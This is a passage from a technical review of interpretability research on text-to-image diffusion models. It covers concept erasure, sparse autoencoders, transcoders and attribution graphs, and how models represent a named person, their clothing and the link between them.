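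Gradient ascent trains the model to become worse at generating images of the concept. It left the least of the concept to recover, but recognition of unrelated concepts was also much lower than with UCE or ESD, so some of the apparent destruction may be general damage to the model.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the edited models drew instead. Methods that seemed to destroy a concept tended to replace it with one consistent alternative, while those that seemed to avoid it gave more varied pictures. If the concept were Einstein, a model of the first kind might always draw the same other old man, while one of the second kind might draw all sorts of people. They treat this only as supporting evidence, because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement.

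A more direct test of location is to apply the same erasing method to selected parts and to random ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. They recorded how each linear layer responded over the denoising steps, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. They selected a layer for retraining if its two series of responses were not significantly correlated.

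The results are averages for six concepts: four objects, Van Gogh's style and nudity. The third column shows how often the concept came back when the researchers searched for starting noise that would revive it. The last column gives a CLIP score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions.

| Change to the model | Images without the concept | Concept revived | Match with ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
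| None | 14.2% | – | 25.8 |
| Retrain the same number of random layers | 67.1% | 88.6% | 25.1 |
| Retrain random layers with about as many weights | 74.5% | 85.4% | 25.2 |
| Set the selected layers' weights to zero | 87.5% | 88.3% | 21.5 |
| Retrain the selected layers | 96.8% | 43.5% | 24.6 |

Retraining random layers achieved between 64% and 73% of the increase in concept-free images that retraining the selected layers did, so most of the suppression did not depend on choosing the right layers. Removing Einstein from three-quarters of the images by retraining a few layers would not show that he is located in them, because retraining randomly chosen layers could have produced the same result.

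The selection of layers made a much bigger difference to whether the concept could return. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate localisation matters, but the selected layers might have more influence on pictures of any kind. To rule that out, researchers could try to erase the parachute by retraining the layers selected for the church.

There is some reason to expect this to partly work. Li and colleagues selected layers for 40 concepts, and the overlap for certain pairs was as high as 0.71, measured as shared layers divided by all layers in either set. Two sets of six layers would have this overlap if they shared five. The selections also depended on the starting noise. Those based on 20 random seeds overlapped by only 45% on average with those based on 60.

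For the parachute, the researchers selected 6 of the model's 264 linear layers, and after retraining none of the test pictures showed a parachute. But the match between pictures and ordinary captions fell from 25.8 to 19.6, far more than for the other five concepts. The model had lost more than parachutes, so the result doesn't show precise localisation.

Two other methods in the same study erased the parachute by changing sets of weights with no weights in common. RECE, which changes only cross-attention, removed it from 97.5% of pictures. ConceptPrune, which zeroes weights in the second layer of the MLPs, removed it from 93.5%. Both left the match with ordinary captions almost unchanged. The unmodified model already failed to show a recognisable parachute in 23.5% of pictures, but that is a small part of either result. Since changing either set of weights suppresses the parachute, suppression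 alone doesn't establish where it is located. The model probably needs both parts normally, so interrupting either one stops the parachute from appearing.

Li and colleagues also tried to restore Van Gogh's style after erasing it with their own method. They kept the edited weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights on 2,000 pictures in his style. The share of test pictures lacking the style fell from 99% before this training to 6.5% after 50 steps. Much of the style may still have been in the model, or the model may have relearned it from the new pictures. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how quickly the same training works for a style the model had never learned.

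Li and colleagues show example pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after erasing celebrities, but give no success rates. Lu and colleagues tested only objects and styles. None of these studies measured whether a person's clothes remained after the person was removed.

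## Sparse features and the circuits between them

Removing weights or neurons one at a time can miss a concept that the network represents as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation spread over many neurons. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and directions make this possible. In a space of $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly so. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a bound that guarantees at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ directions of length 1 whose dot products with one another are no larger than $\varepsilon$. For activations of 1,280 numbers, the bound guarantees about 1.8 million directions with dot products of at most 0.3.

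When a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts interfere with each other. As an invented example, suppose a network with two neurons represents Einstein by the direction (1, 0), a raincoat by (−0.5, 0.87) and an umbrella by (−0.5, −0.87), and that each concept has strength 2 when present. The last three columns give the dot product of the activation with each direction.

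| Picture shows | Activation | Einstein | Raincoat | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Raincoat | (−1, 1.73) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Einstein and raincoat | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so we shouldn't call it the Einstein neuron. If we ignore negative dot products, we can use the directions to identify a single concept perfectly. When Einstein and the raincoat are both present, we can still identify the right two concepts, but they appear at half their true strength. The scheme therefore works best when only a few of the possible concepts are present at once. Real activations have many more dimensions, so there is less interference.

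### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Researchers don't know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them by rebuilding each activation from a few items in a large dictionary. For an activation $h$, it calculates

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h-b)+c\big),\qquad h'=b+\sum_{\rho}s_\rho f_\rho$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $s_\rho$ is the strength of feature $\rho$, and $f_\rho$ is its direction. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to lower

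$$L=\lVert h-h'\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features. In the example above, with $b$ and $c$ set to zero and the three directions as the rows of $W$, the autoencoder rebuilds the activation for Einstein exactly, and the loss is $2\lambda$. For Einstein with the raincoat, it produces (0.5, 0.87) instead of (1, 1.73), and the loss is $1+2\lambda$.

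Surkov and colleagues use a common variant that drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ strongest features at each position. An extra term in their loss can make features that have stopped responding useful again. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) instead keeps the strongest features across a whole batch, so some positions can use more features than others. None of these methods needs labels, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, and no feature is guaranteed to match "Einstein" or "raincoat".

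### Clothes and characters in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one to four steps. They trained autoencoders on what four of its transformer blocks add at each image position, using 1.5 million prompts and 5,120 features per block. For one block in the first half of the U-Net, they used GPT-4o to name each feature from the images that activated it most.

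The paper lists the names of the first ten and last ten features, which are effectively a random sample. Six of the 20 concern clothes or eyewear: upper-body clothing, dresses, glasses, sneakers, zipped sports jackets, and clothing fabrics. None represents a particular person, but 20 features are too few to conclude that the block has no such feature.

A feature's name only approximately describes when the feature responds. The researchers ran the model on prompts that resembled a feature's name, and on average the feature was active in at least part of the image in 60% of the pictures, compared with 6% for a random baseline. Some of the misses may come from imprecise names or from pictures that didn't follow the prompt. But a raincoat could still appear in a picture without activating the feature named after raincoats.

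Surkov and colleagues' closest case to a person in a garment is the prompt "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ ...". In the block whose features GPT-4o named, one feature responded to the sloth, and pushing it strongly negative removed the character's animated-looking face. Doing the same to a second feature changed the type of suit, and doing it to a third changed the shirt. A later block had features for collars and for the buttons on the suit. The character and his clothes therefore had separate features in the same block, which a ranking of blocks could not have revealed. The separation was not complete, because another feature that was active on the suit seemed to represent costumed characters at festive events. This is also a single illustrated prompt, and Surkov and colleagues did not measure how much the suit changed when they removed the face.

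The researchers tested the features more systematically by moving them between pictures. For example, the model drew "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes" from the same noise, and a segmentation program outlined the two animals. In the run that drew the bunny, the researchers then added the pig's most distinctive features and subtracted the bunny's. In eight of the nine kinds of edit they tested, sparse features brought the picture closer to the new description than neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere.

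Edits to objects mostly used features from one block in the second half of the U-Net, while edits to colour, material, background and style mostly used features from the next block. A raincoat may therefore depend on one block and its yellow colour on the next.

With ten features per position, the dictionaries accounted for only 59% to 74% of the variation in what the blocks added, so the researchers edited the original activations instead of replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstructions.

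### When layout and style become fixed

SDXL Turbo takes too few denoising steps to show much about timing. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of denoising. To label the features, they ran object detectors on 40,000 generated pictures. They labeled a feature "dog" if the area where it was active overlapped enough with the outline of a dog.

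They then used the labels to predict where the nouns in 5,000 new prompts would appear. At the first step, features from the U-Net's middle block gave outlines that overlapped the true ones by about 26%, measured as shared area divided by combined area. The model's estimate of the picture at that step showed no visible sign of where the objects would be. Accuracy largely levelled off by the middle of denoising. These results agree with the finding that linear probes could recover an object's outline from a picture that still looked like noise.

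To find out what they could still change, Tinaz and colleagues strengthened and weakened features in the middle block at different stages:

| Stage | Moving a bee, book or dog to one quarter of the picture | Adding a cartoon, beach or painting look |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object moved | The layout changed, but the style did not appear |
| Middle | The layout stayed the same | The style appeared and the layout stayed the same |
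| Final | Only small details changed | Only minor textures changed |

In one middle-stage attempt to move a book to the top left, the large book stayed where it was and a tea cup in that corner turned into a book.

The evidence for these stages consists of example pictures, without success rates. The early failure to change style may instead have come from the choice of feature. Each stage had its own autoencoder, so the researchers had to find an early feature to match the cartoon feature from the middle stage. They chose the one whose object labels were closest in meaning, and it may not have represented cartoons at all. They also point out that the U-Net's skip connections carry information around the middle block, so an intervention there can fail.

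### Replacing an MLP with readable features

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place. It does not show how an earlier feature produces a later one, because the MLPs between them transform their inputs in complicated ways. Mazur and colleagues therefore used transcoders in their study of FLUX.1 schnell. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

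$$L=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-TC(x,t)\rVert_2^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{MLP}(x)_j)}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here $TC(x,t)$ is the prediction for input $x$ at denoising step $t$, and $z$ contains the strengths of the transcoder's features. Dividing by the variance puts blocks with large and small outputs on the same scale.

They trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for the text stream and one for the image stream in each of the first 16 blocks. When they replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, the pictures kept their composition and main shapes but differed in fine detail. In the three blocks where they compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders of the same design, the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output equally well or slightly better.

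Several features would be relevant to the raincoat prompt. A text feature in the middle of the analysed blocks responds to personal names in general, such as "Jeff Bridges" and "Rachel Ray". Image features at the same depth respond to moustaches and beards, or to the area around a person's nose, and an earlier image feature responds to red jackets, life vests and buckets. Mazur and colleagues describe no feature specific to one real person. FLUX.1 might represent Einstein with a combination of such general features, or with a specific one they did not find.

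### How an attribution graph splits a feature's input

An attribution graph explains why one feature was active. The researcher chooses a prompt, a denoising step, a target feature and a position, runs the model normally, and then holds three things at the values they had in that run:

- the factors by which the normalisation layers divide,
- the attention weights, and
- the error of each transcoder, meaning the part of the MLP's output that it failed to predict.

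If the same features also stay active, earlier features can affect the target only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The target's input $h^*$, its value before ReLU, then splits exactly into contributions:

$$h^*-b^*=\sum_{\text{sources}}A_{\text{source}},\qquad A_{\text{feature}}=z\,(g\odot r)\cdot f$$

The constant $b^*$ includes everything that doesn't depend on the sources. For a source feature, $z$ is its strength and $f$ is its direction. The block scales its MLP's output by $r$, and $g$ is the rate at which $h^*$ changes with the running sum of activations at that point. $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With $z=3$, $f=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $r=(1,\,0.5)$ and $g=(2,\,-1)$, the feature's contribution is $3\times(1.2-0.4)=2.4$.

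The other sources are the transcoders' errors and the original inputs, which are the noisy latent and the encoded prompt. An image feature for yellow, at a position on Einstein's chest, might have these invented contributions:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Text feature for the word "yellow" | 4 |
| Text feature for things that are often yellow, active on "raincoat" | 3 |
| Text feature for grey skies | −1 |
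| Transcoder errors | 3 |
| Original inputs | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

If we subtracted the contribution of the word "yellow", 6 would remain, and the coat could still come out yellow because raincoats often are.

Each source feature has sources of its own, so Mazur and colleagues repeat the calculation for the most influential ones, up to 1,000 times per graph. This takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes. Adding up each feature's contributions from all positions reduces the graph to about 900 nodes, but can hide a feature that supports the target at one position and opposes it at another.

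To prune the graph, the researchers score each feature by its influence along every path to the target. They first turn the contributions to each node into shares, ignoring their signs. If feature A supplies half of the input to B, and B supplies 30% of the input to the target, the path from A through B has strength 0.15. In each stream they keep the top-ranked features that together account for 80% of the influence, and then the connections that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 310 nodes and 16,000 connections, still far too many to read, so they look at the strongest nodes and group similar ones by hand.

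The graphs were checked by removing single features in the original model and measuring how other features changed. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features. A graph is therefore a useful guide to which features matter, but it will often rank two of them in the wrong order.

### From the prompt to the picture

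Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of FLUX.1 schnell's four denoising steps. On average, sources in the text stream supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step, 28.6% at the second, 11.1% at the third and 5.4% at the last. Sources in the image stream supplied the rest. The text stream's share fell in nearly the same way in FLUX.1 dev at steps with similar amounts of noise. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still supplied 36% at the last of the four noise levels, so the prompt's influence may last longer in some models than in others.

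The researchers confirmed the pattern by suppressing the text features for "cat" in 36 runs, using 12 prompts. Suppression in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppression in the last two removed it from none.

To suppress the features, the researchers multiplied their strengths by −30 instead of setting them to zero, and in other interventions they used multipliers as extreme as −80. As with steering, these results show that the features can control the picture, but the results are weaker evidence that the model needs those features in a normal run.

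### Features that work in the background

A graph can also reveal features that affect a concept without responding to its name. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues compared five concept features, which respond to the words "baseball bat", with five context features, which respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". They multiplied each set by −15 in 48 runs. Annotators judged the pictures without knowing which set the researchers had changed.

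| Features suppressed | Still bat-shaped, but no longer a baseball bat | Object replaced or gone |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the concept features often produced a different object, such as a ball, while suppressing the context features usually left a plain wooden stick. Suppressing both sets left a recognisable bat in only 2.1% of the pictures.

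The size of the context effect depends on what counts as a baseball bat. When a vision-language model classified the same pictures, the 87.5% figure fell to 37.5%, because the model counted many of the sticks as bats. Under both classifications, suppressing the context features produced this result more often than suppressing the concept features did.

Some connections in the graphs are negative. In the graph for an image feature that responds to cats, the researchers found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and lowers the activity of cat features. They tried to turn dogs into cats in 36 runs per condition:

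| Intervention | Pictures with a cat |
|---|---|
| Dog features × −60 | 1 |
| Cat-suppressing feature × −60 | 0 |
| Dog features × −20 and cat-suppressing feature × −30 | 13 |

The first intervention removed the dog from 29 pictures but almost never produced a cat. The third was much more successful, which suggests that the model has to stop suppressing cats before it can draw one. However, the third pushed the dog features less hard than the first did. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and a run with the dog features at −20 alone would show whether it matters. If names work the same way, "Einstein" might suppress other faces as well as produce his own.

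Graphs can also help a researcher choose between two similar features. Features in blocks 11 and 12 both respond to reflections, and the graph for the block 12 feature shows the block 11 feature as its main source. The researchers suppressed each in turn. Among the images in which the reflection weakened or disappeared, the water or mirror stayed intact in 86.4% when they suppressed the block 11 feature and in 37.5% when they suppressed the block 12 feature. The earlier feature was more specific, which the researchers could not have learned just from where the two features were active.

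### Colours that come with the object

FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for "a white stop sign". The graph for an image feature that responds to red areas suggests why. Some of its input comes from text features that are active on "stop sign" and link the object to red, and this input can outweigh the effect of the word "white". Multiplying the red feature by −80 corrected the colour in a minority of pictures. When the researchers also suppressed three of those text features, 26 to 30 of every 30 pictures had the right colour. They got similar results for a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate.

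Changing four features might work better than changing one, no matter which three the researchers add. To test this, they changed four features each time and varied how they chose the other three. They used eight prompts with 30 pictures each, and one annotator judged the results without knowing the condition.

| How they chose the companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
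| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference between 82.1% and 76.7% is not statistically significant, so a simple search for features that are active together corrected the colour about as well as a graph that takes 40 minutes to build. The graph's advantage was destroying fewer objects, but when a vision-language model judged the same pictures, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

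The graph did better on other models, where only the vision-language model judged the pictures. Among FLUX.1 dev pictures in which the object was wrongly red before the intervention, the graph's features corrected 81.9% and destroyed 7.2%, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for features that are active together. Among such pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features corrected 65.7% and destroyed 33.3%, compared with 41.4% and 57.6%.

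The most informative failure was "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where the graph's features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 FLUX.1 schnell pictures. Across all eight prompts, the object was lost in 13.8% of 240 pictures, or 33, so the other seven prompts lost only three objects in total. A stop sign can remain a stop sign without its red, but Mazur and colleagues explain that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so removing the association with red removes the fruit too.

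This affects what the raincoat prompt can show, because many raincoats are yellow and a yellow coat could get its colour from the adjective, the noun or both. "Albert Einstein wearing a blue raincoat" would be a better test. The strawberry also suggests that separability depends on the pair of concepts. Einstein's coat is probably separable, like the stop sign's colour, because he is recognisable without it. His white hair may be harder to separate, like the strawberry's red.

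### Binding a colour or a position to an object

The graphs offer some clues about binding, the assignment of an attribute to the right object. For the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for an image feature that responds to red contained text features for "left". When the researchers swapped the two objects, the graph contained features for "right" instead. These position features were active on the red object's whole phrase as well as on the position word, so the text stream had already grouped the object with its position. The T5 encoder may have done this before FLUX.1 received the prompt.

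Interventions supported this. Strengthening the features for "right" and reversing those for "left", both by a factor of 10, put the red object in the right half of the picture in 85% of 80 runs. Reversing "left" alone by the same factor did so in 39%. Strengthening "left" and reversing "right" kept the composition the same in 97.5%, as expected, because the object was already on the left. The method works only within a narrow range of factors. A factor of 3 had almost no effect, and a factor of 30 degraded most of the pictures beyond recognition. Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable position features in the image stream.

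The evidence on colour is weaker. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for an image feature that responds to blue contained a few text features for red, with contributions between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest. Mazur and colleagues suspected that these features cause colour leakage, in which one object takes another's colour. Across 16 such prompts, multiplying the red features by 30 turned the blue object red in 25% of pictures and the surroundings red in 62.5%. Amplifying red this strongly could spread it anywhere, so the result does not show that these features cause ordinary leakage. A better test would suppress them in pictures where the colour had leaked without intervention.

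The method also doesn't explain how the model sets its attention weights, which is a central part of binding. These weights determine whether the cup's positions take in more information from "blue" or from "red", but a graph treats them as fixed. It can show that information about yellow reached Einstein's chest, but not why it went there rather than to the man beside him.

### How much a graph explains

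Each graph accounts for one feature at one position and one denoising step. Explaining a picture of Einstein in a raincoat would require separate graphs for his face, the coat and its colour, probably at several steps. Mazur and colleagues did not trace any named person.

A graph is incomplete even for its single target. Earlier features supply 84% of the input to be explained when the target is a text feature, but only 46% when it is an image feature. For image features, another 30% comes from errors, which include features that the search did not follow up, and 12% comes directly from the inputs. The rest is lost to thresholds and pruning. The graphs also stop at the sixteenth block, and FLUX.1 has 41 later blocks that can still change the result.

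A feature may also have the right meaning but little effect on the picture. For "a room without a cat", the researchers found features for emptiness in the text stream that were active on "without", but FLUX.1 still drew a cat in more than 90% of the pictures. Multiplying these features by 30 raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while reversing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time.

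The case studies came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs. Mazur and colleagues kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. But in every case a person could make sense of the graph, so the success rates do not measure how often that would be possible for a concept chosen in advance.

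## The person, the garment and the link between them

The raincoat prompt has three parts: the man, the coat, and the fact that he is wearing it. If the three were fully separable, some components would matter for his face, others for the coat, and perhaps others for who wears what. The evidence is strongest for the man, and most of it concerns his name in the prompt.

### When a name becomes a face

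The image network normally receives only the output of the text encoder's last block. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, stopped the encoder early instead. They took the vectors $h^l$ after block $l$, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and gave the result to the image network:

$$x_l=\mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h^{l})\big)$$

They did this at every fourth block in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP encoder, and in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. For 30 celebrities, they asked whether each picture showed a person, whether the gender was right, whether the hair, clothing and general style were right, and whether the face was recognisable. The broad characteristics appeared first, and recognisable faces appeared only in the final layers.

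Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually rather than looking it up in one layer. Using causal tracing, Basu and colleagues found a single causal state in the first self-attention layer of the same model's text encoder. These findings seem to conflict, but they could be compatible because the later blocks still process the restored vector in causal tracing, whereas Diffusion Lens skips those blocks. The first layer could contain enough to identify the subject, and the remaining blocks may still be needed to put that information in a form the image network can use.

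For the same reason, the vectors from block 12 may produce a generic face either because they don't yet specify who the man is or because they specify him in a form that did not appear in the image network's training.

The description that the image network receives becomes more specific from block to block. Diffusion Lens therefore shows when a name is ready for use, but not which parts of the image network turn it into a face.

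### Names as points in a space

If the vectors at the name's positions contain the information about who appears, moving them into another prompt should move the person too. *MagicNaming* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion XL by taking the encoder's output at a celebrity's name and inserting it into the encoded version of a different prompt, between the start token and the first word. The same person appeared in the new scene. This restoration test indicates that the name's vectors are sufficient to bring in the person, though for real celebrities the evidence consists of example pictures.

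They then trained a network to predict such vectors from a photograph, using 810,000 images of 42,000 celebrities, so that a user could insert people the model cannot draw by name. Pictures made with these predicted names matched their prompts at least as well as the unmodified model's did (an average CLIP score of 38.2 against 36.3), so adding a person didn't make the model leave out the rest of the scene.

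Their figures on identity are harder to use. The faces in their pictures had an average similarity of 0.56, against 0.34 for the unmodified model. But by their description, they compared each picture with a random one from a set of 1,000 that came from 20 reference photographs. About 95% of the pairs would then come from different photographs, so a high score could mean that different people looked alike.

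Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, worked one stage earlier, with the vectors that enter Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They collected 691 names that the model could draw reliably and kept the first two tokens of each, roughly a first name and a surname. For each of the two positions, they computed the average vector $\bar C$ and the main directions $b_1,\dots,b_{512}$ in which the names differ. A new person is then

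$$\hat v=\bar C+\sum_{j=1}^{512}\alpha_j b_j$$

where the numbers $\alpha_j$ say how far to move in each direction. A blend of two names, $\lambda v_1+(1-\lambda)v_2$, still gave a human face, and so did the average of all 691. "A person" may thus be what the names have in common, while the differences between them determine which person appears.

This is weaker evidence for a special region of names than it sounds, because 512 directions cover two-thirds of the vectors' 768 dimensions. With only 64 directions, similarity to the target face fell from 0.21 to 0.11.

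Both studies locate a person in the input to the image network, where a person is easiest to find because the prompt puts them there. Inside the network, the closest result for a single person is still the experiment that steered pictures toward Obama, but it did not test whether his clothes stayed the same.

### One unit or a bundle

A name could bring in only a face, or it could bring in a whole look, including hair and usual clothes. Diffusion Lens supports the second possibility. Annotators could judge whether a picture had the celebrity's style before the face was recognisable, so the name supplied at least some of that style separately from the face. But the question covered hair and clothing together, so the answers don't separate white hair, which is part of how people recognise Einstein, from a dark jacket, which he could take off.

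Teaching a model a new person can tie that person to other details of the photograph used. Yuan and colleagues learned a vector for each person from one photograph. When they did not restrict the vector to the space of celebrity names, similarity to the target face rose from 0.21 to 0.25, but the match with the prompt fell from 0.25 to 0.14. An unrestricted vector can fit everything in the photograph, including the pose and background, which then reappear in every new picture. Restricted vectors combined better with other words, perhaps because the model was trained on pictures of celebrities in many settings.

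The extreme case is a thing that always looks the same. Won, Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, tested planets, landmarks and artworks. Stable Diffusion 3 resisted prompts such as "Earth is a purple planet". Either it ignored the colour or it put the colour somewhere else. They describe this failure with conditional mutual information. If $A$ is the name, $b$ the requested attribute and $x$ the picture, the failure is

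$$I(x;b\mid A)\approx 0$$

This quantity measures, in bits, how much the picture depends on the attribute once the name is fixed. Suppose half the prompts for Einstein specify a raincoat and half specify a jacket. The value is 1 bit if the pictures always follow the prompt, and 0 if he always appears in a jacket, in which case the model's output does not separate him from his clothes.

Won and colleagues reduced the problem by adding the output of the text encoder's first block to the final text vectors during the early denoising steps. Scores for following the prompt rose by up to 19.1 percentage points. The image network could therefore draw at least some of the unusual versions, and the text it received was part of the problem. The addition may also give the words of the prompt more weight.

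Won and colleagues found the effect strongest for things whose appearance varies little. A person should therefore be less rigid than the Earth, because photographs of the same person show different clothes. By the same reasoning, a celebrity who always wears the same outfit would be harder to put in a yellow raincoat than one with a varied wardrobe. Comparing the two kinds of celebrity would be an easy way to measure how strongly a model associates a name with particular clothes.

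### The garment

"Albert Einstein" refers to one man, whom a picture either resembles or doesn't, but "a yellow raincoat" could be any of many coats, in different lengths and fabrics, with or without a hood. The coat's outline also depends on the wearer, because the sleeves follow the arms and the shoulders follow the pose. The components that draw the coat therefore need information about the body, and removing them could also damage the body in the image.

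Scoring a garment is also less certain than scoring a face. A face-recognition program compares a picture with photographs of the real man. A judge scoring the coat has to decide whether a yellow jacket counts as a coat, and whether one yellow sleeve is enough to call a coat yellow.

The word for a garment, like a name, can depend on a single token. Kaplan and colleagues found that the "T" in "T-shirt" could represent the whole item in FLUX.1, though the letter means nothing by itself. An experimenter who removed only the vector for "shirt" might wrongly conclude that the text was unimportant for the garment.

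In *MultiCompose*, Zhang, Zhao and Gao (2026) provide direct evidence on worn items, using 30 particular plush toys, cats and dogs instead of people. Most of their 21 attributes were things to wear, including a coat, a jacket, a cape and a hat. For each subject, they trained a separate set of key and value weights for Stable Diffusion XL's cross-attention layers. They therefore knew that the subject's identity was in those weights, while the clothes came from the ordinary model and the prompt.

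To draw two dressed subjects together, they ran the first 10 of 50 steps with a general prompt such as "a cat wearing tie and a dog with sunglasses". Only then did they switch on the weights for the particular cat and the particular dog, each in its own region of the picture. The rough picture could thus contain the tie before the network had any information about which cat would wear it. At least in this procedure, identity and clothing can enter at different times. (The later prompts also mentioned the tie, so it did not have to survive from the first ten steps unaided.)

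Their scoring is useful for the raincoat prompt because it separates three things. One score measures whether each subject looks like its photographs, another measures whether the item is on the right subject, and a third counts errors:

$$\mathrm{MIS}=0.5\,\text{leak}+0.35\,\text{confusion}+0.15\,\text{missing}$$

An item leaks if it appears on another subject. Confusion means the model drew something similar but wrong, such as a jacket instead of a coat. In the table, higher is better in the first two columns and lower is better in the last.

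| Version of the method | Identity | Item on the right subject | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.774 | 0.627 | 0.392 |
| New name free to drift from its category word | 0.789 | 0.444 | 0.487 |
| No general prompt at the start | 0.618 | 0.584 | 0.586 |
| No limit on attention to the other subject's items | 0.773 | 0.596 | 0.648 |

In the second row, the made-up name for a cat was free to move away from the word "cat". The cat remained as recognisable as before, but the model dressed it much less reliably. This resembles what happened to the free vectors that Yuan and colleagues learned from photographs, and it suggests that a person's name must stay close to an ordinary category, such as "man", for the model to dress that person. This version scored highest on standard measures of similarity to the photographs, possibly because an undressed cat looks more like them.

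The third row shows nearly the opposite pattern, with a large fall in identity and a small one in dressing. Zhang and colleagues removed steps of a procedure, not components of a network, so the two rows do not establish a double dissociation, although together they look like one. Without the general prompt, the output also collapsed to a single subject, so much of the fall in identity may simply reflect a missing animal.

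The last row shows why a single dressing score isn't enough. The right subject wore the item almost as often as before, but errors rose by more than half. This can happen because the cat's tie still counts as correct when the dog wrongly wears one too.

Two results come closest to showing how a person and their clothing are linked. SDXL Turbo has separate features for a sloth and his tuxedo, and it is mostly at later steps that a language decoder identifies clothes the prompt didn't mention. Neither result comes from an experiment that removed a garment's components and scored the wearer's face.

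### Same words, different wearer

With one person in the picture, it is hard to tell whether a model represents the link at all. A network that drew a man and a coat independently would probably still put the coat on the man, because coats in photographs are usually on people. The link becomes visible when a second person could wear the coat:

- "Albert Einstein in a yellow raincoat and Marie Curie in a grey suit"
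- "Albert Einstein in a grey suit and Marie Curie in a yellow raincoat"

Both prompts contain the same words, so a list of the people, garments and colours in the picture would be the same for both. Only the assignment differs. Huang and colleagues turn this difference into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let $F$ be the list of features in a scene, $O$ the list of complete objects (here, who wears what), and $Z$ the activations. The binding information that the features don't already supply is

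$$I(O;Z\mid F)=H(O\mid F)-H(O\mid Z,F)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If the two prompts are equally common, knowing the features leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the assignment. Activations that settle the matter contain 1 bit of binding information. Activations that allow a perfect probe to be only 90% sure each time leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so they contain 0.53. A bag of concepts, with everything present and nothing linked, contains none.

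In the vision transformer that Huang and colleagues tested, a linear probe on the token that summarises the image recovered less than 1% of this information, while a nonlinear probe recovered 42%. On the text side of a generator, the full set of text vectors nearly always contains the whole bit, because the token sequence preserves word order. A high value there would show only that the encoder hadn't erased the sentence, and not whether the image network uses the information, which is what matters.

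### Binding in the text encoder

Diffusion Lens suggests roughly when the link becomes usable. In DeepFloyd, pictures of a single object became correct between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Toker and colleagues compare the early layers to a bag of concepts. At intermediate layers, one prompt produced a raccoon, a rocket and the right two colours, but the rocket did not turn blue until the last layer. "A cake on a cloud" first produced a cake decorated with a cloud, then a cake with clouds as frosting, and finally a cake sitting on a cloud.

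The encoder's last layer doesn't always give the best picture. About 80% of the simple prompts that failed, which described one coloured object or one object in or on another, had produced a correct picture at some earlier layer. So the encoder can lose a link after making it usable. Failures with famous people seldom followed an earlier success, presumably because the model could not draw those people at all.

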